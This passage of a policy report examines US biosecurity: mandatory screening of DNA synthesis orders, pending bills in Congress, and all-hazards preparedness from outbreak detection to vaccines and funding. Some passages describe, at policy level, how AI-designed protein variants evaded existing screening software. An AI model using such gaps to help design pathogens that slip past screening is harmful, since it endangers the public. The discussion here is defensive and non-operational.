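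Foreign suppliers are harder to regulate. Gronvall notes that the policy applies only in the United States, but Hopkins thinks American rules could spread through trade, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to meet American standards. She also describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and recommends aligning the US rules with international standards. Market access gives the United States leverage over companies that want to sell to American universities, but not over those that sell only in their home countries.

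Esvelt also worries that each supplier sees only its own orders and may miss a pattern spread across several suppliers. Shared records would help, but they would make it harder to keep orders confidential. A drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is developing, and under the new policy an outside screener may see them and the supplier must keep its records for eight years. Some companies presumably bought benchtop synthesizers to keep their designs in-house, and requiring permission for each job would partly defeat that purpose. Screening orders on the supplier's own computers or in encrypted form would reduce the exposure, as would a rule that lets investigators open records only for a specific case.

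NIST has also warned that AI could design sequences of concern that current screening tools fail to detect. CSIS wants the government to replace today's uneven, list-based checks with a standardized system that uses AI. NTI wants NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. This testing is more urgent, because without it nobody can tell whether a new system is better.

### What Congress has in front of it

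Supporters of a law have been unusually united. The June letter, which GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) dates to June 3, asked for rules on synthesis machines as well as DNA orders. Its signatories included Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and the heads of the AI companies he has criticized. They conceded that the evidence on present-day risk is "genuinely mixed". Three former White House biodefense officials, Gerald Parker, Elizabeth Cameron and Kenneth Bernard, also signed, but Borio, who held a similar post, did not.

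Several signatories run companies that make DNA, including Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies. Their support is evidence that the industry can accept the rules, but they also stand to gain from a law that imposes the same costs on cheaper rivals. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. NTI also has a stake because it develops screening software. It would be sensible for NIST to judge screening tools by their results on test orders, whoever built them.

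The campaign group ARI (2026) traces the idea of mandatory gene synthesis standards to the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a bill from Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey. Representative Julia Brownley later led a letter in which five Republicans and five Democrats urged the White House to require screening.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, were still pending on November 12, 2026. NTI sees strengths in each and wants the sponsors to merge them. The combined bill would cover every DNA supplier, reseller and benchtop synthesizer manufacturer, whether or not the buyer has federal funding, and would apply to their sales at home and abroad. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules and would review them every two years. NIST would test the screeners.

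Such a law would close the gap for private buyers and be much harder for a new president to undo. The June signatories asked Congress to pass it this session, but very little time remains. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI is already aiming for the early months of the next Congress.

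## Which defenses work against any outbreak?

Tests, vaccines and hospital beds are useful whether an outbreak starts with an animal, a laboratory accident or a design from an AI model. Borio's public record on these defenses is far fuller than on AI. In *Medical and Public Health Preparedness and Response*, Borio (2015) described the FDA's work on medical countermeasures to a Senate committee, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together with pandemic flu and drug-resistant infections. This is all-hazards biodefense, which uses one shared set of capabilities to prepare for natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks.

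In that testimony Borio was speaking for her agency. She wrote more freely in *Act Now to Prevent an American Epidemic*, an article with Gottlieb that KFF Health News' *Lessons on Dangers of Not Having Enough Doctors When an Epidemic Hits* dates to January 28, 2020. It warned that school closures and border screening could "at most buy time" against the new coronavirus. Some infected travelers would have no symptoms, and the checkpoints had no rapid test. Her later remark about "speed bumps" makes much the same point, that a delay is useful only if someone uses it to build a defense.

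Later in 2020 she served on a Council on Foreign Relations task force. Its report, *Improving Pandemic Preparedness* (Burwell, Townsend and colleagues), lists her among the members who endorsed it but also signed an additional or dissenting view. Members endorsed the report's "general policy thrust", so she did not necessarily support each recommendation. The task force concluded that decades of American and international planning had produced only an illusion of preparedness.

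### Noticing an outbreak

Doctors are often the first to notice a new disease. Nuzzo (2020) told a House subcommittee that clinicians in Wuhan raised the alarm because several pneumonia patients were linked to the same seafood market. Viral pneumonia in flu season would not have worried anyone by itself. This kind of detection works for any pathogen, but only if people become sick enough to go to a hospital and a doctor sees the connection. Thomas Bollyky, who co-directed the task force, wanted a "sentinel network" of health care facilities around the world that would quickly share data on new diseases, according to Axios' *How to prevent the next pandemic* (2020).

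Once scientists have a pathogen's genetic sequence, they can make a clinical test for it. The usual kind, PCR, copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until a machine can detect it. PCR is cheap and accurate, but each test finds only the pathogen it was designed for.

Wastewater monitoring applies similar tests to sewage. Infected people shed traces of many viruses, so one sample from a treatment plant can cover a whole city, including people who never see a doctor. The sample can't show who is infected, and a laboratory that tests only for known viruses will miss a new one.

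Metagenomic sequencing avoids that problem by reading all the genetic fragments in a sample. Software then looks for anything suspicious, such as an unfamiliar sequence that becomes more common every week. The method is expensive because nearly all the fragments come from harmless bacteria. If one fragment in 100 million came from a new virus, a laboratory that read a billion fragments would find about ten from the virus. If the virus were ten times rarer, the laboratory would find about one, which is too little to recognize it.

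The Belfer Center considers current detection too reactive because health agencies often identify a threat after it has begun to spread. It suggests wastewater monitoring, air sampling and metagenomic sequencing to shorten the delay. The gain could be large, since if infections double every four days, an alert 12 days earlier comes when there are one-eighth as many infections. But officials still have to act on the alert, and in 2020 most of the delay in the United States came after it.

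### From a sequence to a working test

The dates below count from the day China shared the coronavirus sequence, about January 10, 2020.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 20 | 10 | Doctors confirm the first US case |
| February 4 | 25 | HHS makes the emergency declaration for tests, and the FDA authorizes one from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| February 5 | 26 | The CDC starts sending kits to about 100 public health laboratories |
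| February 29 | 50 | The FDA loosens its rules for other laboratories' tests |
| December 11 | 336 | The FDA authorizes the first vaccine |

The physician Junaid Nabi notes in *Biodefense Blind Spot* (2026) that the 2022 national biodefense strategy aims to deploy a test for a new pathogen within 30 days. The CDC's Covid-19 test would have met that target, but the first kits did not work properly, and laboratories around the country had to scramble for a replacement (Baird, *What Went Wrong*, 2020). Before it sent out the kits, the CDC had done all the testing itself and had examined only about 500 suspected cases. A better target would be the number of accurate tests laboratories can run each day.

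The CDC noticed the outbreak promptly. Its *Coronavirus Disease 2019* records that the agency had a team managing its response by January 7. The delays came later and had causes other than slow detection.

HHS took about a month to make the declaration that let the FDA authorize tests. The Daily Journal's *U.S. response to outbreak questioned* notes that for MERS, another coronavirus, HHS had acted before the United States had any cases. More money would not have shortened the delay much, because the department already had the legal power to act.

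The faulty kits are a better argument for investment. The government could pay a second manufacturer to be ready and an independent laboratory to check the first batch. Both expenses would be small compared with the damage from several weeks of undetected spread.

Rules caused much of the remaining delay. After the FDA loosened them, American laboratories developed tests within days, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Coronavirus Testing Delays Show Why Federal Health Care Rules Need Thorough Review*. Heritage, a conservative think tank, uses this to argue for lighter regulation, though it accepts that inaccurate tests can make an epidemic worse. *Priorities for the US Health Community Responding to COVID-19* (2020) adds that officials had been testing only people with symptoms who had been to China. Wider testing soon found patients with no link to China.

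The country had managed this better in 2014. On the day the faulty kits started going out, Ron Klain (2020), who had coordinated the White House response to Ebola, told a House subcommittee that the number of US laboratories able to test for diseases like Ebola had risen from three in September 2014 to almost 100 by the end of that year.

### Developing and testing a countermeasure

Many countermeasures have only one likely buyer. A company that makes an anthrax drug, for example, may sell it only to the government's stockpile. Gottlieb told senators that such sales often don't cover the cost of development, according to FDAnews' *Medical Countermeasures Are an FDA Priority, Gottlieb Tells Lawmakers*. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of HHS, therefore pays for late-stage development, and Project BioShield buys the resulting products. In 2015 BARDA's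 director, Robin Robinson, said the agency had supported more than 160 products, with nearly 20 approvals since 2007.

Researchers can't infect volunteers with anthrax to test a drug. Under its Animal Rule, the FDA can instead use animal studies to judge whether the drug works, if the results reasonably carry over to people. Borio testified in 2015 that the agency had approved an anthrax drug for children even though, for ethical reasons, nobody had studied it in children.

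Researchers can run trials in patients during a natural outbreak, but they have to be quick. During the Ebola epidemic, Borio (2014) reported in *Examining Medical Product Development in the Wake of the Ebola Epidemic* that the FDA had reviewed applications for vaccine trials in less than a week and was helping the National Institutes of Health design a common protocol for testing several treatments in one trial. The treatments can share a comparison group, so fewer patients go without an experimental drug, and researchers don't have to negotiate a new design for each treatment.

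Borio insisted on proper trials even though patients were dying and supplies were short. She warned that without such trials, it might be impossible to learn whether a treatment helped, did nothing or caused harm. About 15 months later, in *Examining the U.S. Public Health Response to the Zika Virus*, Borio (2016) accepted that an emergency can justify more risk and uncertainty than usual, but only if the trials produce data that researchers can interpret.

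The trial of ZMapp, an antibody treatment for Ebola, shows how hard that is. The epidemic was ending by the time the trial was under way, and researchers enrolled only 72 patients. Of the 35 who received standard care alone, 13 died, compared with 8 of the 36 who also received ZMapp. The researchers put the probability that the drug helped at about 91 percent, short of the 97.5 percent they had required in advance. An earlier start might have shown whether the drug worked, which is a good reason to agree on protocols and recruit hospitals before an outbreak.

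### Authorizing, making and storing it

In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product if early data suggest that its benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. It had authorized six Ebola tests by November 2014 and a seventh by the following February. For known threats, companies and agencies can do much of the paperwork in advance. Borio described files they prepare with data on a product's safety, effectiveness and intended use. The FDA had used this process to ready stockpiled products for smallpox, anthrax and pandemic flu. Preparing these files seems to be one of the easiest ways to save time, although nobody can complete one for a pathogen that does not yet exist.

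Manufacturing needs much more money. The Federation of American Scientists' *Expanding the Health Policy Mission of the Veterans Health Administration* reports that drug companies supplied up to 169 million doses of flu vaccine to the United States in the 2019–2020 season, and that large vaccine makers were already close to capacity. It estimates that about 230 million Americans would need to be vaccinated to protect the country from COVID-19. At two doses each, that is 460 million doses, nearly three times the flu supply. The government responded with Operation Warp Speed, which Nabi says cost $18 billion. The program paid companies to start making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

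A stockpile avoids this wait, but only for threats that somebody predicted. The stored drugs also expire. Borio described a federal program that tests them and extends the expiration dates of those that are still good, so the government doesn't have to replace them.

CEPI, the vaccine fund that Borio advises, wants countermeasures ready within 100 days of a new threat. The G7 countries supported the goal, but nobody had achieved it when FP Analytics (2024) reported on it. For COVID-19, day 100 would have been in mid-April 2020, almost eight months before the first vaccine authorization.

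AI is likely to help most with the early steps. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense expects it to summarize thousands of studies in seconds, notice unusual patterns in health data and speed up the design of countermeasures. NTI's *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks* also proposes using it to detect engineered outbreaks. Nabi describes a test of the software that screens DNA orders, in which researchers used AI to create 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins. Existing software missed many of them, and for some proteins it missed every variant. Updated software caught 97 percent. The update improved screening, but the test used designs on a computer and gives little indication of how much sooner a vaccine would reach patients.

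In 2020, trials and manufacturing delayed COVID-19 vaccines more than design did. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine by January 13, days after the virus's sequence appeared, but testing and producing it took most of a year. Years of earlier work on coronaviruses had made the fast design possible, so AI could save more time on a virus that few people had studied. To reach 100 days, however, governments will mainly need faster trials and factories that are ready to start.

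### Getting supplies to patients

Before a patient gets a dose, HHS declares the emergency, the FDA authorizes the product, and the CDC advises on who should receive it. Federal officials then send supplies from the Strategic National Stockpile to the states, which pass them on to hospitals and local health departments.

In 2020 this chain did not work well. The Council on Foreign Relations task force reports that states and cities competed for scarce medical supplies, including from foreign sellers. Responsibility was spread across the federal government, 50 states and 2,634 local and tribal health departments. The task force wanted one White House office to coordinate federal agencies and run regular exercises with the states. It also asked for a review of who is responsible for what, which would cost little and might prevent much confusion.

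Hospitals need preparation too. After Ebola, the government set up a four-tier network of hospitals to identify, isolate and treat people with dangerous infections. Klain told Congress that nothing like it had existed in 2014, because many investments made after the 2001 anthrax attacks had been allowed to lapse.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

The US consistently neglects biodefense between emergencies. Every administration since 1996 has published a plan for biological threats, but Congress has never fully funded one and no administration has fully carried one out, according to The Republic of Agora (2026). When an epidemic comes, the money arrives late and all at once. In November 2014, for example, when Ebola was already spreading in West Africa, the White House had to ask Congress for an extra $6.18 billion.

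Funding for the CDC's main preparedness program for states and localities, which supports laboratories and contact tracing, fell from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020. Nabi puts it at $735 million for fiscal 2024, which is less than half the 2002 amount after inflation.

Federal vaccine policy has also changed direction. In May 2025 HHS announced a program called Generation Gold Standard to develop universal vaccines based on whole inactivated viruses. In August it began to wind down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, and said it would favor platforms that it considered safer and broader. A universal flu vaccine would be extremely valuable if it worked. But mRNA vaccines are the best suited to a pathogen nobody predicted, because manufacturers can adapt them to a new sequence very quickly. Cutting support for them looks like a mistake, whatever their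 merits for seasonal use.

International cooperation has also weakened. The task force wanted the United States to stay in the World Health Organization and strengthen it, but the country left in January 2026. The organization's members have adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but Gavi, which funds vaccines for poorer countries, says they are still negotiating the details. In October 2026, speakers at the World Health Summit in Berlin asked governments to treat pandemic preparedness as a matter of national security. The task force had made the same request six years earlier. Quotidiano Sanità's *Biodifesa. Anche la salute è una questione di sicurezza nazionale* (2026) reports that health funding is collapsing while military budgets grow.

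In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission asked for new investment. Its plan would use AI to look for warning signs of an outbreak in human, animal, plant and environmental data, and to help plan the response. It wants the datasets, test facilities and experts in place before a crisis. It also wants federal agencies to have access to advanced commercial models, and the government to share information about biological threats with AI companies. These are sensible requests, but the commission's AI chapter gives no costs, so Congress would have to work out what to fund first.

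### Does one system suit engineered outbreaks?

Nabi thinks all-hazards biodefense is out of date. He says it made sense when natural and engineered pathogens faced similar biological limits, but an attacker could now use AI to design a pathogen that evades disease surveillance and resists the drugs in the stockpile. He also criticizes the 2022 strategy for not discussing attribution, or how to identify who was responsible. This isn't needed for a natural outbreak, but a government must be able to do it to deter attacks.

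His objection is strongest against fixed products, because a stockpiled antiviral is no help if someone has made the virus resistant to it. But that is a reason to invest in adaptable methods, which would also help with natural outbreaks. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to broaden BARDA's mandate so the agency can work on tools that do not depend on a particular pathogen, for both accidental and engineered threats. Good masks and clean indoor air would also help against any airborne infection, regardless of its genetic sequence.

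Nabi worries that surveillance could miss designed pathogens whose genes resemble nothing in the databases. But he also cites a March 2025 National Academies report that found AI tools could not yet design a self-replicating pathogen from scratch. Even the team that later used AI to make working bacterial viruses started from a well-known natural virus. An attacker in the near future would probably modify a known pathogen, and surveillance could still recognize much of it. An entirely new pathogen would still make people ill, and metagenomic sequencing could detect its unfamiliar sequence as it spread.

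Speed is a more serious difference. A natural outbreak may begin with one infected person, while an attacker could infect 1,000 people in several cities at once. If infections double every four days, a natural outbreak would take about 40 days to reach 1,000 infections. A 100-day vaccine would arrive much too late for many victims of an attack, and the country would depend more on early detection and on protective equipment it already had.

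Nabi also argues that spending on pandemics crowds out defenses against weapons. He estimates that the government allocated about $20 billion to pandemic preparedness in fiscal 2024, while the federal center that tests AI models faced a proposed 35 percent cut for 2026. These figures do not show that one program took money from the other. He endorses a request for $8 million to $10 million a year for NIST's work on AI safety. That is about 0.05 percent of the $20 billion, so Congress could easily pay for both.

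The commission's better solution is to keep one system for all biological threats and add what it lacks. The commission's July list includes reference databases and methods for tracing a pathogen to the laboratory that made it. A separate system for attacks might also go unused for decades and lose its staff and funding, as many of the post-anthrax programs did. Natural outbreaks happen often enough to keep a shared system's laboratories, hospitals and officials in practice.
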